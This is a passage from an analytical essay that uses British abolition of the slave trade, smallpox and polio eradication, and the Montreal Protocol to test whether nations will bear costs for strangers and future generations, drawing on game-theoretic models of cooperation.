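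The sugar duties are better evidence, because the people who paid them included the people who wanted abolition. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that favoured sugar from Britain's own colonies over slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Over eleven years, that was almost three times the compensation paid to slave owners. Some supporters had expected to lose money from the beginning. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade and said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended.

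About 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. This number includes soldiers, officials and members of inland expeditions as well as sailors, so it is much larger than the 1,587 naval deaths that the memorial's campaigners cite. Britain also had war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853.

Britain's rivals gained from its campaign. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805 and 15% in 1850. It kept up the campaign for decades while its competitors grew, although Waring and colleagues feared that competition between groups would rule out this kind of restraint. Britain was the world's strongest naval power and was getting richer in other ways, so it could withstand falling behind in sugar.

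### A trade at its height

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave a less flattering account, arguing that the sugar islands were already in economic decline and that ending slavery served the progress of British capitalism. If so, the campaign would illustrate the cost explanation, since Britain did the right thing once it stood to lose little money by doing so.

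Most historians now reject the decline thesis, because the figures for the years before 1807 show growth. European colonies in the West Indies, the United States and Brazil imported 771,000 enslaved people in the 1790s, only slightly fewer than in the peak decade before. Sugar production reached a record in 1805. Britain's shares of the slave and sugar trades were rising, and the British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked between 1803 and 1807. The West Indian economy declined after abolition, and largely because of it. The historian Howard Temperley, quoted on the Victorian Web, judged that expanding the slave trade would apparently have served British interests best.

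A version of Williams's argument is more convincing for emancipation in 1833. The price of cane sugar had been falling since 1815, and the West Indian planters mattered less to Britain than before. That probably made emancipation easier, though it does not explain why Parliament still had to pay £20 million for it.

Strategic motives are harder to dismiss, and they help to explain why ministers accepted abolition in 1807. The historian Robin Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, a review of Richard Huzzey's book *Freedom Burning*, points out that abolition gave a government at war with Napoleon a noble cause to offer a weary public. It also kept the Americans, who were about to ban slave imports, from claiming the moral high ground. But these advantages only weakly explain why Britain persisted for sixty years, mostly in peacetime, while the policy damaged its relations with France and the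 United States.

Some foreign observers suspected that Britain wanted to stop rivals from using the slave labour it had denied to its own colonies. Kaufmann and Pape reply that when Britain began to press hard against the trade, in the late 1830s, success would mainly have raised the price of tropical goods for British buyers. The West Indian planters would have benefited, but by then they had no political influence.

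### Thinking slavery wrong and acting against it

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery immoral. After a court case in 1772, people widely believed that any slave who reached Britain became free, and few writers still defended slavery in principle. Yet Britain had no significant movement against slavery until the early 1780s.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says it is normal for people to hold a value without acting on it. They hear of something terrible, agree that it is, and go about their day. Brown compares eighteenth-century slavery with eating meat today, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway because everybody else does.

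Brown argues that the American Revolution turned private discomfort with slavery into a political issue. Slavery had benefited everyone in the empire except the enslaved, so nobody with power gained by raising the subject. Once Britain and its colonies quarrelled, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. Little changed at the time, but people could now be publicly blamed for slavery.

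The people who then took up the cause had other purposes too. For Quakers, giving up slaves was at first a way to reinforce their distinct identity. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's most energetic campaigner, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown thinks that every abolitionist except Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, had another aim that mattered at least as much, and that this did not make them insincere.

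If that is right, Britons were morally immature in that they saw slavery was wrong for decades before they did anything about it. More knowledge or better arguments would therefore probably not have moved them much sooner. They acted only once their convictions were tied to some other concern, and Brown doubts that this had to happen. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

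### The Saints' bargain

Kaufmann and Pape argue that religion drove the campaign. Protestant Dissenters such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who stood outside the established Church of England, supplied nearly all the movement's money and organisation. The law barred them from universities and various offices. They saw the bishops, the aristocrats who ran Parliament and the planters who persecuted their missionaries as parts of a single corrupt system, and attacking slavery was a way of attacking all of it.

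The abolitionists, including the conservative Anglicans among them, also believed that God punished nations, and they feared it. In 1807 one of these Anglicans, James Stephen, told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the reason England faced war and possible revolution. Jonas thought that fear could stand in for virtue only when the danger was close to those who caused it. These abolitionists thought they were in that position, although only a believer could see the danger.

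Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for humanity as a whole played a smaller part in the campaign than its admirers suppose. The abolitionists' morality was far from fully inclusivist. Most knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn freed people into pious and docile workers. Brown adds that hardly any of them asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly everyone on the European side believed in racial inferiority to some degree.

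The contrast between parochial and universal motives can be overstated, however. People who feared that God would punish England for the slave trade must have believed that the trade wronged Africans. The campaign's best-known image was a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Clarkson reported that it horrified everyone who saw it, though it did not refer to divine punishment of England.

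Committed abolitionists were too few to pass a law on their own. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5% of adults in 1807, and William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, could count on about thirty committed votes in the Commons. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the abolitionists' success to a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes for each other's causes. The abolitionists, whom opponents nicknamed the Saints, agreed on nothing except slavery and had no other votes to trade. They could offer a party only the credit for supporting a popular moral cause.

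Politicians had good reason to want credit for abolishing the slave trade. In 1791 and 1792 abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who had voted at the last election. Abolition let Tories show that an unreformed Parliament listened to the public, and it disturbed the domestic order much less than wider voting rights or equality for Catholics would have done. It was also the only reform the Whigs could get.

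Even so, the French Revolution delayed the bargain for more than a decade, because conservatives came to fear that any reform would lead to revolutionary violence. Then in 1802 Napoleon brought slavery back to the French colonies, and opposing slavery became patriotic in Britain. The victory at Trafalgar in 1805 made the empire safer, and the prime minister's death early in 1806 brought in a coalition determined to pass abolition.

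By 1833 the Saints had many committed supporters in Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 had given the vote to many Dissenters, who now made up about 21% of the electorate, and between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats. In 1833 the campaign presented nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of people who could vote.

Enslaved people also put pressure on Britain to end slavery. After a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, militias led by planters killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. This disgusted much of the British public and especially enraged Dissenters. Blackburn describes slave revolt and the campaign in Britain as converging on the act of 1833. Bennett and Dawkins (2023) argue that British commemorations have neglected the enslaved people who started and hastened abolition.

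Slave revolts sometimes set the campaign back in the short run. The uprising that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 frightened Parliament away from reform. By 1804 the former slaves had defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti, which made them Britain's allies in practice. They were fighting for their own freedom, so their contribution did not depend on altruism.

Kaufmann and Pape's account poses a problem for Persson and Savulescu's view that moral enhancement is necessary. Britain accepted real losses for outsiders although only a minority of its people felt strongly about them, and the close balance between its parties explains much of why that minority succeeded. Persson and Savulescu could fairly answer that the minority owed its strength to decades of preaching, a kind of moral education, but that would mean moral education can achieve more than they allow. Kaufmann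 and Pape chose Britain because it was an extreme case, and they warn that this single case cannot show whether their theory holds elsewhere.

### The votes to keep the patrols

The patrols grew, but their results stayed poor. The West Africa Squadron had fewer than ten ships on station before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Critics in Parliament wanted to bring the ships home. *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, by the naval historian Anthony Sullivan, records that in 1850 the Commons defeated William Hutt's motion to do so. Hutt's committee had investigated the campaign.

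The economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan analysed such votes in *The Long Campaign* (2025) and found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, best explained support for the patrols. Tabarrok says he ordinarily looks for material interests behind political decisions, but he accepts their conclusion in this case.

Their finding is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's emphasis on party politics. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties' vote shares never differed by more than 16 percentage points, which was less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate, so neither party could safely offend them. An MP might have voted for the patrols out of his own conviction or because of his constituents' views, and it is hard to tell which from voting records. Habit and national prestige also mattered. The Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821, and by 1850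 some politicians argued that Britain would look foolish if it gave up.

The patrols also cost less than any other item in the table. The sugar duties were a harder test of Britain's principles. In 1841 the Whig government proposed removing the duties that kept out slave-grown sugar, but 33 of its own MPs deserted it and the government fell. In 1846 Parliament voted to equalise the duties, since cheap sugar was popular with hard-pressed families. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever.

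Blackburn thinks politicians offered the larger squadron as compensation for the cheap sugar. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, the main abolitionist body, disliked the exchange because it opposed the use of gunboats and had wanted to keep the sugar duties. Few abolitionists had asked for a similar tax on slave-grown cotton, the raw material of Britain's largest export industry. Britain paid for a modest naval budget and eleven years of expensive sugar, but never extended its antislavery principles to the cotton its mills used.

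### What ended the trade

According to Tabarrok's summary of Gwee and Tan, the British navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Over roughly the same period, traders landed around two million people in the Americas, or about 13 for every person the navy freed. The patrols may also have deterred some voyages, but Gwee and Tan judge that they reduced the trade only modestly. The large drop followed Brazil's 1850 law against the trade. The number of captives shipped across the Atlantic fell from about 435,000 in the 1840s to about 179,000 in the 1850s. Boccia and Malerbi (1977), in *O contrabando de escravos para São Paulo*, found that smugglers kept landing Africans in that province for some years after the law, in falling numbers.

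Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with about 80% of the trade's elimination. Gwee and Tan's figure is lower, but it covers only what warships achieved by catching slavers at sea, while the 80% includes the bans that Britain pressed Brazil and Cuba to enforce. It was much easier for a willing government to police its own beaches and markets than for warships to find ships in an ocean.

Brazil's government had not wanted to end the slave trade. An 1831 law had declared every newly imported African free, but officials ignored it, as the encyclopedia entry *Queirós Law* explains. Traders illegally landed about 718,000 people over the next twenty years, according to Graden's *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* (2010).

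Historians disagree about why Brazil acted against the slave trade in 1850. Some credit the British navy and the Brazilian ministers who responded to it. Graden gives more weight to fear of slave revolts. In January 1835 about 600 Africans, many of them Muslims, fought soldiers and police in the streets of Salvador for three hours. The president of the province called each new captive a barrel of gunpowder thrown into a mine. In 1848 police in the southern town of Pelotas uncovered a plot that they believed involved 1,500 slaves.

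The historian Jeffrey Needell objects that planters bought more Africans than ever in the years after the Salvador revolt, so they cannot have been very frightened. Graden answers that planters needed labour and put short-term profit ahead of long-term danger, which fits Persson and Savulescu's argument. The timing suggests that British pressure, rather than fear of revolt, was the immediate cause of the effective law against the trade. Fear had been strong in 1835 without stopping the trade, whereas the law followed within three months of the British attacks on Brazilian harbours. But the two causes were connected. Graden finds that the sight of British warships off the coast encouraged slaves to resist, which gave ministers another reason to give way.

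The people whom the navy took off slave ships seldom got the freedom the campaign had promised. Until 1834 the law treated them as property of the Crown. British officials forced at least 8,000 into the army and navy and bound many others, including children, to unpaid service for up to fourteen years. In Sierra Leone, colonists at first bought them from a cattle pen. Later, officials shipped about 15,000 to the West Indies to fill the labour shortage that emancipation had caused. Britain thus gained soldiers and labourers from its long effort against slavery, which the theologian Nigel Biggar, in *The Truth about Slavery*, calls "imperial penance".

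Many more people benefited without encountering a British ship, because traders stopped taking captives to Brazil after 1850. Some of these people remained enslaved in Africa, where demand for captives persisted and in some places grew as farmers produced more palm oil for European buyers. Around 1900, at least a million people were still enslaved in the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria.

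## The eradication of smallpox

Smallpox killed almost a third of the people who caught its severe form and left many others scarred or blind. In 1958 it was still killing about two million people a year. By 1980 it was gone, and it remains the only human disease ever eradicated. The countries that eradicated it gave up very little, whereas Britain gave up income for sixty years to end a profitable slave trade. Even so, the smallpox campaign nearly failed for lack of money.

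### A vote without a budget

According to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, the first assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) made smallpox a priority in 1948, and its regional body for the Americas voted in 1950 to begin eradicating the disease there. WHO's director-general proposed a worldwide campaign in 1953, but several governments objected that it could not work. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the proposal in 1958 and offered 25 million doses of vaccine to start the campaign. The assembly approved the campaign unanimously in 1959.

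It then provided almost no money. Planners thought that vaccinating the 977 million people in affected areas would cost 10 cents each, or about $98 million. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* reports that actual spending in the early 1960s was about $0.5 million a year. At that rate, spending $98 million would have taken almost 200 years. WHO had staked its reputation on eradicating malaria, and the malaria campaign took a fifth or more of its funds during the 1960s and was going badly. Governments reported as few as one smallpox case in a hundred, so nobody knew where the disease was. In India, vaccinators with quotas to fill vaccinated the same schoolchildren many times and missed those who were not at school.

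In these years some 30 countries stopped the disease from spreading, but it persisted in most of sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia and Brazil. In 1966 the assembly agreed, by a margin of two votes, to spend $2.4 million a year, about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme.

### Finding the cases

The intensified programme began on 1 January 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, when 10 to 15 million people were catching smallpox each year. Henderson's teams had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. They soon also had a two-pronged needle that made each vial enough for four times as many people, and a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

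The campaign at first aimed to vaccinate nearly everyone. In western and central Africa, however, the teams found that smallpox spread more slowly than most people had thought, and that they could stop an outbreak by acting quickly. They searched for cases, isolated the patients, traced the people those patients had met, and vaccinated everyone nearby. This worked because anyone who could pass on smallpox had an obvious rash. An infected person took up to 17 days to become infectious, and by then most patients were too ill to travel. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in the region were free of the disease.

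War undid some of the progress. Refugees carried smallpox back into Bangladesh in 1972, after its war of independence. Tens of thousands of health workers then searched for cases in the Asian countries that still had the disease, and ended transmission in the last of them in 1975. In Ethiopia, teams using helicopters contained the last outbreak in August 1976, but people fleeing civil war had taken the disease into Somalia. The last natural case occurred there on 26 October 1977. Searches continued for two more years, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

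### The country that does least

In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett tries to explain why this effort succeeded when many others fail. He treats eradication as a "weakest link" problem, in which the result depends on the country that does least. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, vaccinating a fraction p of the population reduces that number to (1 − p)R. The disease dies out when this number is below 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/R. If R is 6, a country must vaccinate more than five people in six. Every country has to exceed the threshold, even if the average across countries is high, because one that falls short can reinfect the rest.

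Countries have better incentives to eradicate smallpox than to clean a shared sea, although eradication sounds harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the ten countries spends 3 a year protecting its people against imported smallpox, and that eliminating the disease at home costs 10 once. No country can stop vaccinating while any other still has smallpox. Once nine have eliminated it, the tenth can end the need for vaccination everywhere, including at home, by eliminating it too. At the 3% discount rate Barrett uses to convert future savings into a present sum, saving 3 a year forever is worth 100 today, so the tenth country pays 10 and gains 100. In the polluted sea it did best by letting the others pay, but here it would lose the benefit itself if it refused.

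Economists call smallpox eradication a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which every country keeps vaccinating and one in which every country eliminates the disease. To reach the better outcome, each government only needs to trust that the others will do their part. No world government has to enforce this, which matters because WHO has no power to punish countries.

The arrangement can still break down at the last country. If the tenth country has a mild form of smallpox and hardly vaccinates, it might save only 0.2 a year. That is worth less than 7 today, so the country would not pay 10 for it, and the other nine would lose 900 between them. Ethiopia was in a similar position. Its smallpox was mild, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that famine was a much bigger problem. The obvious solution is for other countries to pay, since any one of the nine would gain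 even if it covered the whole cost alone.

Most poor countries needed help as well as assurance. India decided to launch its own campaign a month after the 1959 vote, and it stood to gain about as much as the United States did. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, attributes the campaign's early failure to a lack of managers and technical skill, not a lack of interest.

### Four hundred to one

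International donors spent about $98 million on the campaign, and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent about $200 million. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the benefits at more than 400 times the international cost. Smallpox had been costing the world about $1.35 billion a year, and at a 3% discount rate, ending that loss is worth $45 billion, or 450 times the roughly $100 million that international donors spent.

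That ratio leaves out what the endemic countries spent, and it depends heavily on how one values deaths in poor countries. The official history of the campaign valued those deaths by lost earnings in India and scaled the figure up to the rest of the developing world. Another estimate of India's benefit was only about a fifth as large. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, give both estimates for India and the first two ratios below. The third ratio applies the lower Indian figure to every developing country.

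| Yearly benefit | Cost counted | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,420 million | International money only, $98 million | $483 |
| $1,420 million | All spending, $298 million | $159 |
| $572 million | All spending, $298 million | $64 |

The United States had no smallpox by 1967 but was losing about $150 million a year to vaccination, its side effects and port inspections. Ending that loss was worth about $5 billion, some fifty times the whole international bill for eradication, so a government that cared only about Americans should have been willing to pay the entire bill. Other estimates of American spending on smallpox are as low as $15 million a year, but even at that figure the savings would have been worth five times the bill.

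Yet in the first seven years of the programme, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote to a colleague that "we simply don't have the money" to keep the programme there going past May. WHO itself had cut its smallpox budget by 29% while appealing for donations. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history, also describes how the region of the Americas kept smallpox funds it could not fully use, because its director wanted more money for malaria and would not let the total shrink.

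Barrett suggests two reasons. Rich governments may each have hoped that another would pay, and thought it fair to split the cost because everyone benefited. Within each country, nobody lost enough from eradication to oppose it, but the gains were spread too thinly for anyone to lobby for it. Americans saved about 75 cents a person each year and probably never noticed. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* argues that a public that cared strongly about people abroad could have supplied the missing pressure, which implies that the public did not care that strongly, or at least did not speak up about smallpox.

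### Superpowers in competition

The Soviet Union left WHO in 1949 in protest at American influence and returned in 1956. Its proposal to eradicate smallpox let it challenge the Americans and show off its own success in eliminating the disease at home by 1936. It also had a practical reason, because travellers from India and Pakistan were bringing in hundreds of cases a year. The United States largely ignored the programme at first, which it saw as a Soviet project that would compete with its own malaria campaign. Rivalry therefore probably delayed the campaign by several years.

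Cold War rivalry later helped the campaign against smallpox. By 1965 President Lyndon Johnson wanted an initiative to mark a United Nations year of cooperation and to improve America's image during the Vietnam War. Eradicating smallpox would be cheap, visible and hard to object to. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, by the health analyst Nellie Bristol, quotes an American official who said he was speaking "only of hardheaded self-interest", on the grounds that disease and poverty bred communism. The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and the United States spent about $32 million and sent more than 100 technical staff. Both wanted to win over the same newly independent countries, and vaccinating their people was one way to do it.

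Waring and colleagues feared that competing groups would refuse a remedy that helped their rivals. Eradicating smallpox didn't require either superpower to give up anything it was competing for, and both could claim the credit. WHO made cooperation easier because a poor country could accept Soviet vaccine and American advisers without choosing a side. The specialists also worked together despite the political rivalry. The Soviets first objected to an American director, then told Henderson they had looked into his background and trusted him. When some Soviet vaccine turned out to be too weak, he settled the matter privately.

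### Little sacrifice, much skill

The eradication of smallpox is poor evidence that governments are morally mature. For years smallpox killed about two million people annually while WHO's members provided only half a million dollars a year to fight it. The intensified programme required so little sacrifice from rich countries that it does not refute Persson and Savulescu's argument. The best evidence of donors' generosity is the cash that Sweden, Norway and Denmark gave to Bangladesh and India when other funds ran short, though these donors also benefited because they could stop vaccinating once the disease was gone.

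Self-interest does not explain much of what the eradication workers did. They came from 73 countries and worked through wars, floods and famines. Their concern achieved so much because an organisation put it to use. The vaccine was already cheap and heat-stable in 1959, and the benefits to each country were already large, so neither explains why progress sped up after 1967. The difference was that more people were working on the problem full time and they knew more. WHO had about five specialists in the field before 1967 and eventually more than 100 worldwide, and they could at last find out where smallpox was. They could not compel a government to act, but *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, describes how they bypassed unresponsive officials and appealed directly to presidents.

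The campaign also did not depend on concern for future people, although everyone born since 1977 has benefited from it. Governments recovered their money within a few years by ending vaccination, so the interests of living and future people happened to coincide. People alive today would not get the same return from preventing a harm that is a century away.

### Polio

The eradication of smallpox seemed to offer a model, and in 1988 the World Health Assembly voted to eradicate polio, which can paralyse children for life. Cases have since fallen by more than 99%, from about 1,000 a day. The programme was meant to finish in 2000, but its targets are now 2027 for the wild virus and 2029 for strains that descend from the vaccine, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*.

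In July 2026 the end of polio looked close. *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Pakistan had recorded three cases that year and that WHO saw a "historic opportunity". But by late October Afghanistan had registered 42 cases, twice its total for 2025, according to *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) put Pakistan's count at 11 by the end of November, compared with 31 in 2025. These are the only two countries where wild polio has never stopped circulating, and their combined 53 cases already exceed the 52 in 2025. Vaccine-derived strains are more common, with 95 cases worldwide by 29 July compared with 18 of the wild virus (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 2026).

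Polio has been harder to eradicate than smallpox, in large part for biological reasons. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so health workers cannot find each case and vaccinate around it. In Sudan the virus once circulated undetected for more than three years. Children also need several doses of vaccine. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from child to child. Where few children get vaccinated, this spread immunises some who were missed, but occasionally the virus regains its strength and causes paralysis.

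The same problem weakens the incentive on which Barrett's argument depends, because a country gains much less from eradication if it must keep vaccinating afterwards. Barrett estimated that ending polio vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year. But if countries stopped using the oral vaccine, the weakened virus in it could go on circulating and cause outbreaks among children with no immunity. Miller and colleagues found it hard to foresee an end to vaccination, though countries might switch to the more expensive injected vaccine, which contains no live virus.

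Conflict also does more damage to the polio campaign, which has to reach every child repeatedly, than it did to the smallpox campaign, whose teams worked through several civil wars but could concentrate on known outbreaks. In 2004 the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination because local leaders claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. Polio spread from Nigeria to countries that had been free of it, and WHO had to organise emergency campaigns in an area with 300 million people. Afghan officials blame this year's rise in polio on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan.

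Unlike the smallpox campaign, the polio programme has had the advantage of a lobby. Members of Rotary International, a network of service clubs, raised money for it and pressed their own governments to contribute. Donors and governments have now spent more than $18 billion, about sixty times the cost of the smallpox campaign before adjusting for inflation, for a smaller and less certain benefit. Some of them expected to save money on vaccination eventually, but judged by what they were willing to spend for that benefit, the unfinished polio campaign is better evidence of concern for strangers than the successful smallpox campaign.

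That support is now shrinking. The United States has withdrawn from WHO, and Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) put the polio programme's shortfall at $1.7 billion up to 2029. EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan* reports that the programme will concentrate its remaining money on the areas at highest risk, especially in Afghanistan and Pakistan. This makes sense because eradication requires stopping the virus everywhere, but a country that loses its vaccinators can become the next place where it spreads.

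## The protection of the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s chemists realised that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. Nobody could see the damage, which was worldwide and came decades after the gases escaped. Persson and Savulescu would expect people to neglect a problem of this kind. Yet every country has joined the treaty that deals with it, and together they have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals responsible.

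### A warning, a hole and a treaty

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened the ozone layer. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Molina and Rowland saw that this stability was the problem, because almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down. The gases drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only two years before their warning.

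The United States then used almost half of the world's CFCs. After heavy press coverage, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008). The government banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978, but the use of CFCs in cooling and foam kept growing.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to "appropriate measures" but set no limits. Two months later three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone above their station in the southern spring had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". Chlorine does its worst damage on the cloud particles that form in the very cold air over Antarctica.

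When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95%. The European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, preferred to wait and learn more, and Britain was worried about its producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The negotiators agreed to halve CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, the related gases in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988.

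Governments soon went much further, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date for rich countries forward to 1996. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times. *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a Policy Exchange pamphlet by Scott Barrett, the economist who analysed smallpox eradication, explains how one cut led to the next. A panel that included industry experts reported which uses of a chemical had a workable alternative, and governments then banned those uses. Companies learned that a new substitute would probably lead to a ban on the chemical it replaced, and so to a guaranteed market, which gave them a reason to look for more substitutes.

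### The American calculation

Within the Reagan administration, the budget office opposed strict controls and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured them. A study by the president's economic advisers settled the argument by finding that controls would cost far less than expected and bring far greater benefits. The EPA's own figures pointed the same way:

| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
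|---|---|---|
| The United States makes the Montreal cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All countries make the Montreal cuts | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

The EPA expected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165, and that halving CFC use would reduce the number to about 200,000. On these figures, the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the cost, with both measured in 1985 dollars. The cost explanation therefore fits the United States well, since the controls were worth their cost whatever other countries did.

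Sunstein concedes that the numbers were open to question and that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. He thinks the perception that the treaty served American interests mattered more, since no systematic study at the time found it to be against them. Even a large error would not have changed the conclusion that the benefits exceeded the costs. The estimate depended heavily on the discount rate, and the EPA chose a low one. But if the typical benefit lay a century away, adding three percentage points to the rate would have cut its value roughly eighteenfold, far less than the 65-fold cut needed to bring the benefits down to the costs.

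The calculation was self-interested only in a national sense. Many of the Americans whose deaths it counted had not been born in 1988, and officials treated saving them as a good reason to spend money at the time. This fits Imada and colleagues' finding that people give up more for future members of their own group. It also shows that a government can consider effects over 177 years when the price of acting is low enough.

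### DuPont changes sides

The companies that made CFCs could have blocked the treaty. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In the 1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if science showed they were harmful, but it scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. American industry changed its position in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on substitutes. DuPont came out in favour of international limits that year, and in March 1988 announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

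In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) notes that the firms making ozone-depleting chemicals were also the best placed to invent and sell the replacements. The treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. An international limit also suited American firms better than a national one, because it bound their European competitors too. The distribution explanation therefore accounts for part of the treaty's success, since the industry with the most to lose found a way to profit.

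However, the remedy was cheap partly because of the rules. DuPont's chemists could have worked on substitutes throughout the early 1980s, but the company saw little point until governments seemed likely to act. The final cost was below the EPA's estimate of $21 billion because companies kept innovating after the treaty was in place.

### Why nobody stayed outside

A poorer or smaller country had less reason than the United States to act alone, and could have profited by making cheap CFCs for everyone else, so the treaty had to give such countries a reason to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett starts from the fact that nobody can force a country to sign a treaty and any member can leave. A treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning its terms make joining and complying each country's best choice.

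Most such treaties achieve little, as the example of the ten countries shows. Cleaning up costs a country 1 and brings every country 0.3. Suppose they sign a treaty that takes effect once four have joined, because four cleanups bring each member 1.2, which is 0.2 more than its cost. None of the four will leave, since the treaty would then collapse. A fifth country would spend 1 to gain another 0.3, so it stays out and gets the 1.2 without cleaning up, as do the other five. The ten countries together gain 8 when they could have gained 20. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) found that three countries can be too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while 200 are not too many on others.

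The Montreal Protocol changed these incentives by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. Suppose that each country loses 0.2 for every country it can no longer trade with. The model in Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016) then gives these gains and losses for one country, depending on how many of the other nine have joined:

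| Others that have joined | No trade ban: join | No trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Without the trade ban, a country always does better by 0.7 if it stays out. With the ban, outsiders lose more trading partners as membership grows, while members lose fewer. Once seven countries have joined, each remaining country does better by joining too. When all ten have joined, no country loses trade because of the ban, since there are no outsiders left.

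The ban makes things worse for the first countries to join, so the ten could also get stuck with no members. This is a coordination problem like that of smallpox. The Montreal negotiators reduced the risk by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. In the example, a treaty that took effect only when the eighth country joined would let countries sign without the risk of being left almost alone.

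Barrett argues that the threat to stop trading was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying CFC products from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, and their own industries would have suffered for nothing. Members never had to ban trade with a country for staying out of the treaty. Negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them, but dropped the idea as impractical. The difficulty of restricting such goods is one reason the treaty's design is hard to copy for carbon dioxide, which almost every factory emits.

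There is some evidence that countries responded as the theory predicts. A study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) cite in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify, because of the trade restriction. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such threats in the laboratory. Groups tried to link trade to the common good less often when the link needed enough votes to take effect than when any single player could impose it, but they succeeded more often and earned more overall. According to the theory, such a scheme is less likely to work if outsiders can retaliate with trade barriers of their own.

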